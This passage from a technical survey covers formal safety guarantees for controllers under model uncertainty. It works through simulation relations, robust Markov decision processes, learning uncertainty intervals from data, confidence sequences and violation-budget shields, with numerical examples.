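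- In the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the parameter lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and ε is 0.1. The state has to reach a target region without leaving a square of side 6.

The results are plots of the guaranteed probability for each starting state. The reported δ for the linear system matches noise with variance 1, but the stated variance of 0.5 gives a δ of about 0.072, which raises the loss over ten steps from 41% to 53%. For the oscillator, the stated equations give a δ of about 0.03 near the centre, at (0, 1), and 0.58 in the corner (3, 3). Schön and colleagues point out that a single δ for all states would therefore give a poor guarantee.

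### From data to a controller

The 2022 method takes the parameter set as given. Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2023) add the learning stage in *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations*. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Use Bayesian regression on recorded data to compute a credible set, which contains the true parameters with a chosen probability given the data and the prior assumptions.
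2. Pick a nominal parameter in the set and compute δ for the worst parameter at each state and input.
3. Divide the nominal model's states into cells. This approximation has its own ε and δ, which add to the first ones.
4. Run the dynamic programme with both errors on the resulting finite model.
5. Apply the controller through the interface and the state-update rule.

The three case studies include a nonlinear and a high-dimensional system.

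The cart example shows roughly how much data step 1 needs. Suppose x′ = ρx + u + w with ρ unknown, and the recorded positions have a root mean square of 0.5. With a flat prior and n measurements, the 95% credible interval for ρ extends about 3.9/√n noise standard deviations on either side of the estimate. At the edge of the lane, δ is about 0.16 for 100 measurements and 0.016 for 10,000. Reaching 0.001 takes about 2.4 million measurements, whatever the size of the noise.

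The 95% is separate from δ. If the true parameters lie outside the credible set, or the equations have the wrong form, the guarantee does not hold for any run. The controller also has to measure the full state to copy it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) reports that methods for learning simulation relations from data typically require this, and that most divide the state space into cells.

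In *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Badings and Abate (2025) define a relation that compares probabilities for the random part of a disturbance and takes the worst case over the part known only to lie in a set. This suits a constant model error much better, because the constant error of 0.05 can go into the set, where it leaves less room in the lane but doesn't lower the guaranteed probability at every step. They demonstrate the relation on a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a steered car, with four state variables.

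### Supervising an unverified controller

A relation of this kind can also protect a system whose main controller is unverified. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, build a "Safe-visor". The designer sets η, the highest acceptable probability of violating the safety specification within a fixed number of steps. A supervisor checks each input from the unverified controller and accepts it only if the violation probability can still be kept at or below η. Otherwise, a safety advisor supplies the input that maximises the probability of staying safe.

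The system has a second player, an adversary whose inputs the controller can't choose, so the (ε, δ)-relation has the same order of moves as an alternating simulation. To build the advisor, Zhong and colleagues divide the states and inputs into cells and compute a controller on the resulting finite game. At run time, the advisor updates the model state through the coupling, records how far the run has progressed towards a violation, and translates the finite controller's input through the interface.

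The relation's δ uses up part of the allowed failure probability η. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, the transfer formula can't certify an η of 5%, even if the finite game is perfectly safe, because the relation alone may fail with a probability of 9.5% over those steps.

Although the guarantee holds for every adversary, using the adversary to represent an unknown model error is difficult because the advisor needs the adversary's last input to update the model state. Another vehicle's movement may be measurable, but a model error can be observed only in combination with the noise, just as θ was. Zhong and colleagues applied the design to a physical quadrotor with an AI-based controller that followed a moving ground vehicle.

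### A guarantee without a time limit

The stochastic neural simulation functions of Nadali and colleagues (2025) are meant to avoid the loss per step. A function V(x, z) ≥ 0 has to satisfy two conditions:

1. α(‖h(x) − ĥ(z)‖) ≤ V(x, z), where h and ĥ are the outputs and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0;
2. for every pair of states and every model input, some true input gives E[V(x′, z′)] ≤ V(x, z).

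By the second condition V doesn't rise on average, like the wealth of the imaginary gambler who bets against the true crash rate. The inequality that limits the gambler's chances also applies here:

P(the outputs ever differ by more than ε) ≤ V(x₀, z₀)/α(ε).

This bound does not depend on the horizon, but it requires the second condition, which rules out many ordinary systems. If the cart and its model each receive fresh, independent Gaussian noise at every step, the gap between them eventually exceeds any ε. The bound must then be at least 1 for every ε, so no V can give a useful guarantee. For the bound to be useful, the noise has to fade, or at least stop separating the outputs, once the two systems are close.

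Nadali and colleagues train one network for V and one for the interface, using black-box simulators and Lipschitz constants as in their deterministic method. They replace the expectation with an average over noise samples, so the guarantee holds only at a given confidence level. At every grid pair, they require the average next V to be below the current V by a fixed margin, to allow for sampling error and for the states between grid points.

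That requirement has the same kind of flaw as the deterministic version. The grid pair with the lowest V would need a successor with a much lower V, but under the Lipschitz conditions, V can't differ that much between the successor and its nearest grid point.

One fix is to let V rise by up to c per step on average. The probability that the outputs differ by more than ε within N steps is then at most (V(x₀, z₀) + cN)/α(ε). This bound has the same form as the barrier bound for random systems, and it also weakens as the horizon N grows.

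## Robust Markov decision processes and uncertainty sets

Simulation relations for random systems compare the true system with a single model, and the guaranteed probability falls at every step where the two may behave differently. A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of transition functions and evaluates a policy under the one where it does worst. If the true transition function is in the set, the guarantee holds without any loss per step.

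Most of the theory of robust Markov decision processes goes back to two 2005 papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and one by Iyengar, who independently showed how to compute policies for these models. Wiesemann and colleagues later identified which kinds of uncertainty set allow efficient computation.

### A game against nature

A robust MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but an uncertainty set 𝒫 takes the place of the transition function. Suilen and colleagues describe it as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. In state s the agent picks an action a. Nature then picks a distribution over next states from 𝒫(s, a), the distributions that the set allows for that state and action, and chance draws the next state. Nature wants the agent to fail, so a policy π has the worst-case value

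min over P in 𝒫 of Pr(safe under π and P).

The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. Modeling the environment as a hostile opponent is only a way to compute a lower bound on a policy's value, and the real environment need not behave that way.

### Why the worst case transfers

Let P* be the true transition function. If P* is in 𝒫, then for every policy π

Pr(safe under π and P*) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of Pr(safe under π and P),

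because the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at one of its members. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the set, and it also works for policies with memory and for expected rewards. It does assume that the true system is an MDP with the same states, so that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

In practice, 𝒫 comes from data and contains P* only with some confidence. If that confidence is 1 − β, the policy computed from 𝒫 achieves at least its worst-case value on the true system with at least the same confidence, a result that Grand-Clément (2026) sets as an exercise in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. The engineer may use the same data to build the set and choose the policy, because containment gives the inequality for all policies at once. This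 guarantee does not apply when an engineer tests many policies on the same recorded runs and reports the best result.

Containment also gives a simulation relation. The robust MDP is the abstraction, nature makes the environment's moves, and each state is related only to itself, so the initial states and outputs match. The step condition holds too. When both systems take an action a in a state s, the true system moves according to P*(s, a), and nature can choose the same distribution because it belongs to 𝒫(s, a). The coupling that pairs every next state with itself then keeps the two systems in the same state with probability 1. Both tolerances, ε and δ, are therefore zero. The controller needs no interface and doesn't have to run the model alongside the true system.

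Conversely, if relating each state to itself gives an exact simulation, then P*(s, a) lies in 𝒫(s, a) for every state s and action a, because only identical distributions have a coupling that pairs each state with itself.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching a goal that the agent can guarantee from s. Then V is 1 at the goal, 0 at failure, and elsewhere

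V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Robust value iteration starts with V = 0 everywhere except at the goal and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. To certify a given policy, the engineer replaces the maximum with the action that the policy takes. To bound the probability of staying safe for H steps, the engineer starts with V = 1 at every safe state and 0 at every bad one, and applies the update H times.

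The minimum over p is called the inner problem, and it is the only difference from the equation for an ordinary MDP. In an interval MDP, where each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, sorting solves it:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value V, lowest first.
2. Give each of them its lower bound. The probability left over is the budget.
3. Go through the list in order and raise each probability to its upper bound until the budget runs out. The last state to receive anything may get only part of its increase.

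This is optimal for nature because moving probability from a higher-value state to a lower-value one always reduces the sum.

Suppose a robot in state s₀ fails at each step with probability 0.01 to 0.03, reaches its goal with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and otherwise stays in s₀, with probability 0.6 to 0.9. The value v of s₀ lies between 0 and 1, so the order from worst to best is failure, s₀, goal. The lower bounds add up to 0.71, and the worst case assigns the remaining 0.29 in that order. Failure gets 0.02, which brings it to its upper bound, and staying gets the other 0.27. The resulting probabilities are 0.03 for failure, 0.87 for staying and 0.1 for the goal. Then v = 0.1 + 0.87v, so v = 0.769, and the robot fails before reaching the goal with probability 0.03/0.13, or 0.231.

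With point estimates of 0.02 for failure and 0.2 for the goal, the same calculation gives 0.02/0.22, or 0.091. Raising only the failure probability to 0.03 would give 0.130. Most of the difference comes from the lower goal probability, because the robot takes longer to arrive and is exposed to the risk of failure for more steps.

The uncertainty set can also change which action is best. If the robot can also take a slower route with precisely known probabilities of 0.01 for failure and 0.05 for the goal, its probability of failing before it reaches the goal on that route is 0.167. A designer who trusts the point estimates would choose the fast route, but the robust solution is to take the slow one.

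The previous section's approach, which subtracts δ at every step, gives a weaker guarantee for this robot. Some distributions in the interval set differ from the point estimate by 0.11 of the total probability, so δ has to be 0.11. Solving v = 0.2 + 0.78v − 0.11 then gives a guaranteed probability of reaching the goal of only 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the robust MDP. The guarantee is lower because the subtraction treats all the unmatched probability as failure, while the intervals limit failure to 0.03 per step.

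### Four shapes of uncertainty set

Intervals bound the error of each transition probability separately. An L1 set instead limits the sum of the absolute errors over all next states to d. The worst-case distribution in this set shifts d/2 of the probability from the states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

A Kullback-Leibler set contains every distribution p with Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)) ≤ r, where q is the estimate. This limits how much probabilities can change relative to their estimates. The worst distribution is typically proportional to q(s′)exp(−V(s′)/λ), and a search over the single number λ finds it. If q assigns zero probability to a next state, so does every p in the set. A Kullback-Leibler set around observed frequencies therefore rules out a fatal transition that never appeared in the data, just as the learned model does.

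A Wasserstein set contains every distribution p that can be formed from q by moving probability between states, provided that the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it moves, add up to no more than a fixed limit. It suits models in which nearby states behave alike and errors mostly consist of assigning probability to a state near the correct one. The designer has to supply the distances, and the guarantee depends on them because they determine which distributions are in the set.

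The table compares the four sets for the robot on the fast route. The three balls are centred on the point estimate and are just large enough to contain nature's choice from the interval set. For the Wasserstein ball, s₀ is at distance 1 from both failure and the goal, which are at distance 2 from each other. The number of possible next states is m.

| Set | What it bounds | Inner problem | Failure before the goal |
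|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | each probability | one sort, about m log m operations | 0.23 |
| Kullback-Leibler, r = 0.038 | relative changes | search over one number, about m operations per trial | 0.31 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.11 | probability moved × distance | linear program with about m² variables | 0.39 |
| L1, d = 0.2 | total absolute error | one sort, about m log m operations | 0.55 |

The interval set ranks best partly because the comparison starts from that set's worst member, and the order can change when the sets are built from data. But the L1 result shows a general weakness, because the L1 set allows the whole error to fall on the most harmful outcome. Here, that raises the failure probability from 0.02 to 0.12 per step.

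Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the inner problem can be solved in polynomial time for polytopes (sets defined by finitely many linear constraints) and for balls in the L1, L2 and similar norms. They list Wasserstein sets among the non-polytopes, but with finitely many states a Wasserstein ball is a polytope, so a linear program solves its inner problem. Grand-Clément lists Kullback-Leibler sets among those that have efficient methods.

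### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation lets nature solve a separate inner problem for each state-action pair. This is correct only if nature's choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choices for the others. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can choose independently for every state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if the choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. Grand-Clément tests for s-rectangularity by checking that any two transition functions in the set can be combined, using the first for some states and the second for the others, and that the result always belongs to the set.

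Suilen and colleagues tabulate what Wiesemann and colleagues proved for the case where rewards are discounted, so that later rewards count for less, and nature chooses once and for all. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and NP-hard problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

| Set | Rectangularity | Policies that suffice | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
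| Convex | (s, a) | one action per state | polynomial |
| Convex | s | fixed random choice per state | polynomial |
| Convex | none | memory and random choice | NP-hard |
| Not convex | (s, a) | one action per state | NP-hard |
| Not convex | s | memory and random choice | NP-hard |
| Not convex | none | memory and random choice | NP-hard |

The case in the fourth row is usually easier to solve than it looks. Grand-Clément shows that the Bellman equation works for (s, a)-rectangular sets even when they aren't convex, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over all mixtures of its members. The problem becomes hard when the sets are so complicated that even a single inner problem is hard. If the set for some state and action is a list of five distributions, the solver can try all five.

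### What nature sees and what it can change

With an s-rectangular set, the result depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before it chooses. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, nature picks a number x between 0.1 and 0.9, and the expected reward is 100 − 50x for action a and 50 + 50x for action b. If nature sees the action, it picks x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b, so the agent's expected reward is 55 either way. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin between a and b and get an expected reward of 75 for every x.

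A certificate can use the value 75 only if the agent really randomises and nothing in the environment responds to the outcome of the coin toss. A fixed physical constant satisfies the second condition. A human driver who watches the robot may respond to the outcome, in which case the certificate should use 55.

Models also differ in whether nature must use the same probabilities each time the system returns to a state. Iyengar showed that this makes no difference for rewards in (s, a)-rectangular models if both sides use policies without memory, and Meggendorfer and colleagues extend the result to undiscounted total rewards for broad classes of uncertainty sets. The possible futures are the same at each return to a state, so the choice that was worst before is still worst. A certificate of this kind therefore also covers a system whose probabilities drift over time, as long as they stay within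 the uncertainty set.

This equivalence requires an unlimited horizon. Suppose only two steps remain and nature can choose between two options or any mixture of them. The first causes failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. The second causes failure with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves the system where it is. A changing nature uses the second option and then the first, which gives a total failure probability of 0.145. A fixed nature must use the same mixture at both steps and can reach at most 0.111. The step-by-step recursion returns 0.145, which is a valid but conservative bound if the environment is fixed.

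### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

Critics of rectangular sets object that they allow combinations of conditions that never occur together. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges in a steady wind that blows from either the west or the east. In a west wind, the robot fails on the first bridge with probability 0.2 and always crosses the second safely. In an east wind, the risks are reversed. The robot therefore crosses both bridges safely with probability 0.8 in either wind. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between the bridges, which lowers the guarantee to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With ten bridges, five of them dangerous in each wind, the robot crosses them all safely with probability 0.33, but the rectangular set guarantees only 0.11.

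The loss arises only when different states have different worst cases. If the west wind were the dangerous one on both bridges, the true worst case would be 0.64, the same value the rectangular set gives.

An (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty set can reduce the worst-case return to zero even when the agent is able to learn. Grand-Clément analyses a model in which one action leads to a good state and another to a bad state. The agent doesn't know which action is which, but the assignment is fixed. After each visit, the agent returns to the start and chooses again. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random every time. With memory, it can try one action, see the result and then always choose correctly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. But an (s, a)-rectangular set that contains both possible assignments also contains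 a model in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the worst-case return over that set is zero.

Dropping rectangularity makes the computation much harder. Grand-Clément presents a proof that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, using the problem of deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The points become states, and nature can choose only transitions that follow the network's links. The probabilities of moving into each state must also add up to 1, which ties the choices at different states together. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every visit to the start, so the worst-case transitions make those visits rare.

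With n states, this constraint limits the average time between visits to n steps. Because of discounting, the worst case would be for every gap between visits to last exactly n steps, which is possible only if the network has a route through all the points. An efficient algorithm for computing the worst-case return would therefore also solve the route problem efficiently.

The engineer can avoid this problem when there are only a few possible environments and the policy is already fixed, by evaluating the policy in each environment separately and taking the lowest result. In the bridge example, this gives 0.8 for the two winds. Finding the best policy is harder. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment on a list is PSPACE-complete.

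If neither method is practical, the engineer can replace a set with dependencies with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The larger set still contains the true transition function, so the guarantee remains valid, though it may be much weaker. The bridge calculation assumes that the wind stays the same, and if the wind can turn, the right answer is 0.64.

### Transitions that may or may not exist

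Over an unlimited horizon, solvers often need to know which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a process that moves to one outcome with probability p, to another with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. If the first outcome is failure, the second is a safe exit, and nature chooses p, then the probability of eventual failure for any p above zero is p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 the process never moves, so the probability of failure is 0. There is therefore no worst value of p, and an algorithm that searches for one cannot find it.

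The Constant-Support Assumption requires all distributions in 𝒫(s, a) to give positive probability to the same next states. The definition of an interval MDP in Suilen and colleagues has the same effect because it requires the lower bound on the probability of every possible transition to be above zero.

For a learned model, the assumption is hardest to justify where safety depends on it most. If a fatal transition might exist but has never appeared in the data, an interval from 0 to 0.001 accurately reflects what is known but violates the assumption. To satisfy it with a positive lower bound, the engineer must know that the transition exists. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that knowing a minimum for all nonzero transition probabilities is enough. The same knowledge removed the obstacle to learning certificates in the work by Akshay and colleagues.

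They also have methods for polytopes that violate the assumption, but those with efficient guarantees cover maximising a total reward or finding a shortest path. Their solver still needs the assumption for minimisation problems, such as minimising the probability of eventual failure. Over a finite horizon, the assumption is unnecessary because H updates give the H-step answer whether or not some transitions might be impossible.

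### When a solver may stop

Value iteration approaches the correct values but may never reach them exactly, so a solver needs a stopping rule. When the discount factor γ is below 1, the solver can stop once an update changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), because all values are then within ε of the correct ones (Grand-Clément). Safety probabilities are undiscounted, so γ = 1 and the threshold is zero, which makes this rule unusable for them.

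Many solvers stop anyway when the values barely change. If the failure and goal probabilities in the robot example are divided by a million, so that nature picks 0.00000003 and 0.0000001, the probability of failing before reaching the goal is still 0.231. But the first update from zero gives a failure probability of only 0.00000003, so a solver that stops when the change is below one in a million stops there and reports that the robot almost never fails. Failure probabilities computed from zero approach the correct value from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk.

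Meggendorfer and colleagues instead compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U in parallel and stop when they are close enough. For the original robot, L starts at 0 and U at 1, and both follow the same update,

new value = 0.03 + 0.87 × old value.

Each update multiplies the gap by 0.87, and the gap falls below 0.001 after 50 updates. A certificate can use U even if the solver has to stop early.

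Upper bounds can get stuck above the true value when the agent can cycle through the same states forever. Suppose the robot may also wait in s₀ and maximises its chance of reaching the goal. The upper bound on that chance starts at 1. Waiting leads back to s₀, whose bound is 1, so every update returns 1 and the bound never falls to 0.769. To fix this, the solver finds all groups of states in which the agent can cycle forever without reward, merges each group into a single state and deletes the actions that only cycle within the group. Under the Constant-Support Assumption, nature can't create or remove such groups, so the solver has to do this only once.

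An older approach turns the robust MDP into an ordinary game by listing nature's possible moves. For a polytope, listing the corners is enough, but an interval set can have exponentially many. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid the list by solving the inner problem again at each update. On a grid model with 10,000 cells, their solver took at most 12 seconds to compute long-run average rewards, while an earlier implementation that lists the corners exceeded the 15-minute limit. Part of the gap may be due to the programming languages, since the earlier implementation is in Python and theirs is in Java.

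A comparison with PRISM, an established model checker that gives no guarantee of precision for these models, shows how computing the upper bounds affects running time. On four interval models with about 20,000 to 220,000 states, the new solver took between 0.7 and 2.2 times as long as PRISM.

Experts disagree on whether policy iteration or value iteration is faster for robust MDPs. Policy iteration alternates between computing the worst case for the current policy and improving that policy. Suilen and colleagues say it seems to be the preferred method because it solves fewer inner problems, though they know of no extensive experiments that confirm this. Grand-Clément expects it to take much more computation than value iteration, since computing the worst case in each round means solving a whole MDP in which nature is the decision-maker.

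## Learning uncertainty sets from data

The robot example in the last section assumed that the intervals were given, such as a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.03. In practice, an engineer has to compute these intervals from counts of how often the system took action a in state s and how often each next state followed. This section assumes that the engineer knows all the possible states and that the sensors report the current state correctly.

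### From counts to a guarantee

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency.
2. Choose a total error δ, the acceptable probability that the learned model is wrong anywhere, and divide it equally among the unknown transition probabilities.
3. Around each estimate, compute an interval that misses the true probability with at most its share of the error.
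4. Solve the resulting interval MDP by robust value iteration.
5. State the result with its confidence: with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the policy is at least as safe on the true system as the computed value.

Step 2 relies on the union bound. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of each interval's probability of missing, whether or not the errors are independent.

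Suppose there are ten unknown transitions, δ is 0.01 and each transition has 1,000 samples. Each interval may then miss with probability τ = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends

√(ln(2/τ) / 2N)

on either side of the estimate, which is 0.062 for N = 1,000. This width depends only on the number of samples, so a failure that never occurred gets the interval from 0 to 0.062. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and is much narrower near 0 and 1. With no failures in N samples, its upper end is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), or 0.0076.

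Even an upper bound of 0.0076 on the failure probability is weak when failures are rare. If the robot takes the action 100 times in a mission, the guaranteed probability of a mission without failure is 0.47 with the Clopper-Pearson interval and 0.002 with Hoeffding's, although the action never failed in the data. Raising the guarantee to 0.99 requires about 76,000 failure-free samples with Clopper-Pearson and over 370 million with Hoeffding.

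Dividing the error among more transitions loosens the bound only slowly, because τ enters through a logarithm. With 10,000 unknown transitions instead of ten, the Clopper-Pearson bound rises from 0.0076 to 0.0144. Collecting separate samples for every state-action pair is a larger burden.

### Failures that never appeared

With an interval from 0 to 0.0076, the failure may or may not be possible, and no finite number of failure-free samples can rule it out. If a robot stays forever in a state where the upper bound on the failure probability per step is positive, its worst-case probability of staying safe is therefore zero, however small that bound is.

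Knowing a minimum p_min for every nonzero transition probability removes the obstacle, as in the work by Akshay and colleagues. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use p_min with intervals. If the lower bounds for the next states already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there can be no other transition. For example, if an action led to the same next state in all 1,000 samples, the lower bound for that state is 0.9924. This rules out other transitions if p_min is 0.01, but if p_min is 0.001, ruling them out takes about 7,600 samples.

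The rule requires far more samples than necessary when an action has several outcomes. If two next states each follow half the time, the sum of their lower bounds exceeds 0.999 only after about 11 million samples. A direct calculation shows that about 14,000 are enough to keep the probability of missing any transition with probability 0.001 or more below 0.001. There are at most 1,000 such transitions, and N samples miss a given one with probability at most 0.999^N.

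Counts also provide no information about actions that the recorded policy never took. A learned model may fill this gap by extrapolating, as in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), where the training data contained 10,000 recorded rows of a robot walking and no falls. In the simulators learned from these rows, new policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The states and commands they visited in the learned simulators were about seven times further from the data than those of the original policy. An interval MDP would have assigned unvisited state-action pairs the interval from 0 to 1 for every next state, including a fall, and so would not have produced a certificate.

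### Sampling until the answer looks right

When the computed guarantee is too weak, one can collect more data and recompute the intervals until it is strong enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published methods do this with intervals designed for a fixed sample size, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

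A 95% interval misses the true probability for 5% of data sets when the engineer fixes the sample size in advance. If the engineer computes an interval from all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. With unlimited batches, the chance is 100%, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√N infinitely often. Some stopping rules therefore always end with an interval that excludes the true probability.

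Sampling until an interval is narrow enough is less dangerous than the worst stopping rule. For a single transition, the width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of samples, so the engineer knows the stopping time in advance and the guarantee still holds. But Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower when the estimate is close to 0, so a lucky run without failures can end sampling early, when the estimate is too optimistic.

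A confidence sequence repairs this. It provides an interval for every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − τ all of them contain the truth at once. The betting intervals for a robot's crash rate work this way. For a failure probability, a simple strategy divides the gambler's initial wealth evenly among all possible values and lets each part bet as if its value were the true one. After N samples without a failure, the wealth bet against a candidate p has grown to

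1 / ((N + 1)(1 − p)^N).

Rejecting every p for which the wealth reaches 1,000 keeps the error at 0.001. After 1,000 samples the upper bound is 0.0137, compared with 0.0076 for the fixed-sample interval, but it holds whenever the engineer stops. The older method splits the error among the possible stopping times. If the engineer may stop after any sample, splitting it in proportion to 1/(N(N + 1)) gives a bound of 0.021 after 1,000 samples.

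Kueffner and colleagues implement several confidence sequences and a test that bets directly on the value of a state without estimating the state's transition probabilities. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. It assumes the engineer knows which transitions exist. It also deliberately visits unsafe states while sampling, which is acceptable in a simulator but seldom on a real machine.

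### Transitions with a common cause

Separate intervals waste data when several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose the ten transitions in the earlier example are all failures of the same radio link, with the same probability. The engineer can then pool their 10,000 samples and use the whole error of 0.01 for one interval. If the samples contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability falls from 0.0076 to 0.0005. This method is called parameter tying, and it works only if the probabilities are exactly equal.

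Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that are different functions of shared parameters. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and its chance of getting a message through at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known weights v₁ and v₂. An interval [l, u] learned at that position becomes a constraint on the parameters,

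l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

All the constraints together define a region that contains the true parameters with confidence 1 − δ.

The region can also bound unsampled transitions. Suppose position A has weights 0.5 and 0.5 and a learned interval of 0.85 to 0.89 for the success probability, while position B has weights 0.9 and 0.1 and a learned interval of 0.93 to 0.95. At an unvisited position C with weights 0.1 and 0.9, the success probability equals twice the one at A minus the one at B, so it must lie between 0.75 and 0.85. Ordinary interval learning would leave the interval at 0 to 1.

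The resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular because the parameters link different states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with one of several larger sets that solvers can handle. The tighter sets take longer to solve. On established benchmarks, their uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than those of ordinary interval learning.

The method assumes the formulas are correct. If the rover's reception also depends on dust and the formulas omit it, the constraints can still leave a small region that excludes the true values. Sometimes the constraints contradict each other and leave no region, which reveals the mistake, but a nonempty region doesn't confirm the formulas.

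### Probabilities that change

All these intervals assume that the probabilities stay the same while the engineer collects data. Suppose an action failed 100 times in 100,000 trials, and then a worn part raises its failure probability from 0.001 to 0.02. After 1,000 more trials with 20 failures, the pooled estimate is only 0.0012, and the narrow interval around it excludes the new probability.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by Suilen, Simão and others, addressed this by giving old data less weight. Each interval has a weight, measured in samples, that determines how slowly it changes with new data. When new data conflict with the interval, the method uses a smaller weight so that the interval adapts faster. In the example, capping the weight of the old data at 1,000 samples moves the estimate to 0.0105 after the same 1,000 trials. The engineer can compute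 a robust policy from the current intervals at any time, but the intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.

### A budget for violations

An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try harmful actions. A shield prevents this by restricting which actions the agent may choose. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield from a learned robust MDP. The designer sets p, the highest acceptable probability of ever violating the safety specification. If the specification depends on the order of events, a small automaton tracks progress toward a violation, and its state becomes part of the MDP state s.

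The shield needs a function β, where β(s) is an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. Robust value iteration computes β. If β at the starting state is above p, there is too little data, or the task is too dangerous, for any shield to guarantee a violation probability of at most p.

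During a run, the shield keeps a violation budget y, which starts at p. Along with each action a, the agent assigns a future budget v(s′) to every possible next state, with β(s′) ≤ v(s′) ≤ 1. The shield accepts the choice if

max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)v(s′) ≤ y.

When the system reaches s′, the budget becomes v(s′). If the agent chooses at random among several actions and assignments, only the average of the left-hand side has to stay within y.

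The rule keeps the budget from rising on average, whatever nature does. The budget is always at least β, and β is 1 in any state where a violation has occurred, so the budget there is 1. The probability of a violation therefore can't exceed the expected budget, which is never more than p. The agent also always has a permitted choice, because taking the safest action and setting v = β uses at most β(s), which is within the budget.

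The robot from the last section shows how the budget works. On the fast route, each step fails with a probability of at most 0.03, reaches the goal with a probability of at least 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. On the slow route, the probabilities of failing and reaching the goal are exactly 0.01 and 0.05, so always taking it gives β = 0.167. If p = 0.2, a fast step requires the budget x for staying in place to satisfy 0.03 + 0.87x ≤ 0.2, so x is at most 0.195. Four more fast steps lower the budget to 0.190, 0.184, 0.177 and 0.169. A sixth would lower it to 0.160, which is less than β, so the shield doesn't let the robot take it with certainty. It does let the robot choose at random, taking a fast step with a probability of 0.28 and a slow one otherwise. Each slow step that ends without an accident raises the budget slightly, and after 21 of them the robot can take another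 fast step with certainty.

A shield that gives each state a fixed list of allowed actions is more restrictive. It would have to ban the fast route entirely, because a robot that always takes it may fail with probability 0.231. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe an earlier shield for interval MDPs as overly conservative because it uses such lists.

They prove that the budget rule, by contrast, blocks nothing unnecessarily. If β is exact, the shield permits every policy that is safe under all members of the uncertainty set, up to differences that don't affect the reward. If β is too high by at most e, the best permitted policy loses at most 2Bε of its total reward, where B bounds the size of that total and

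ε = e / (e + p − β(start)).

For the robot with e = 0.001, ε is about 0.03 and the loss is at most 6% of B. When the shield uses a simplified state that omits details irrelevant to safety, this result also requires every sequence of simplified states and actions to correspond to only one sequence of full states.

If the learned set contains the true MDP, every permitted policy keeps the true probability of a violation at or below p, during training and afterwards. The reward approaches the best that any safe policy could achieve as the data grow, but the proven rate is slow. One term in the bound is ηH/(κ + ηH), where η is the largest difference between the learned and true transition probabilities, H is a bound on the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, and κ is the safety margin that the safest policy leaves. With H = 20 and κ = 0.03, this term is 0.99 when η is 0.1,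 which makes the bound uninformative. The term falls to 0.06 when η is 0.0001.

### Shields built on point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 95%. One version of the robust shield was given the set of existing transitions, and another learned this set using p_min. For comparison, they ran a shield with the exact probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as if they were exact.

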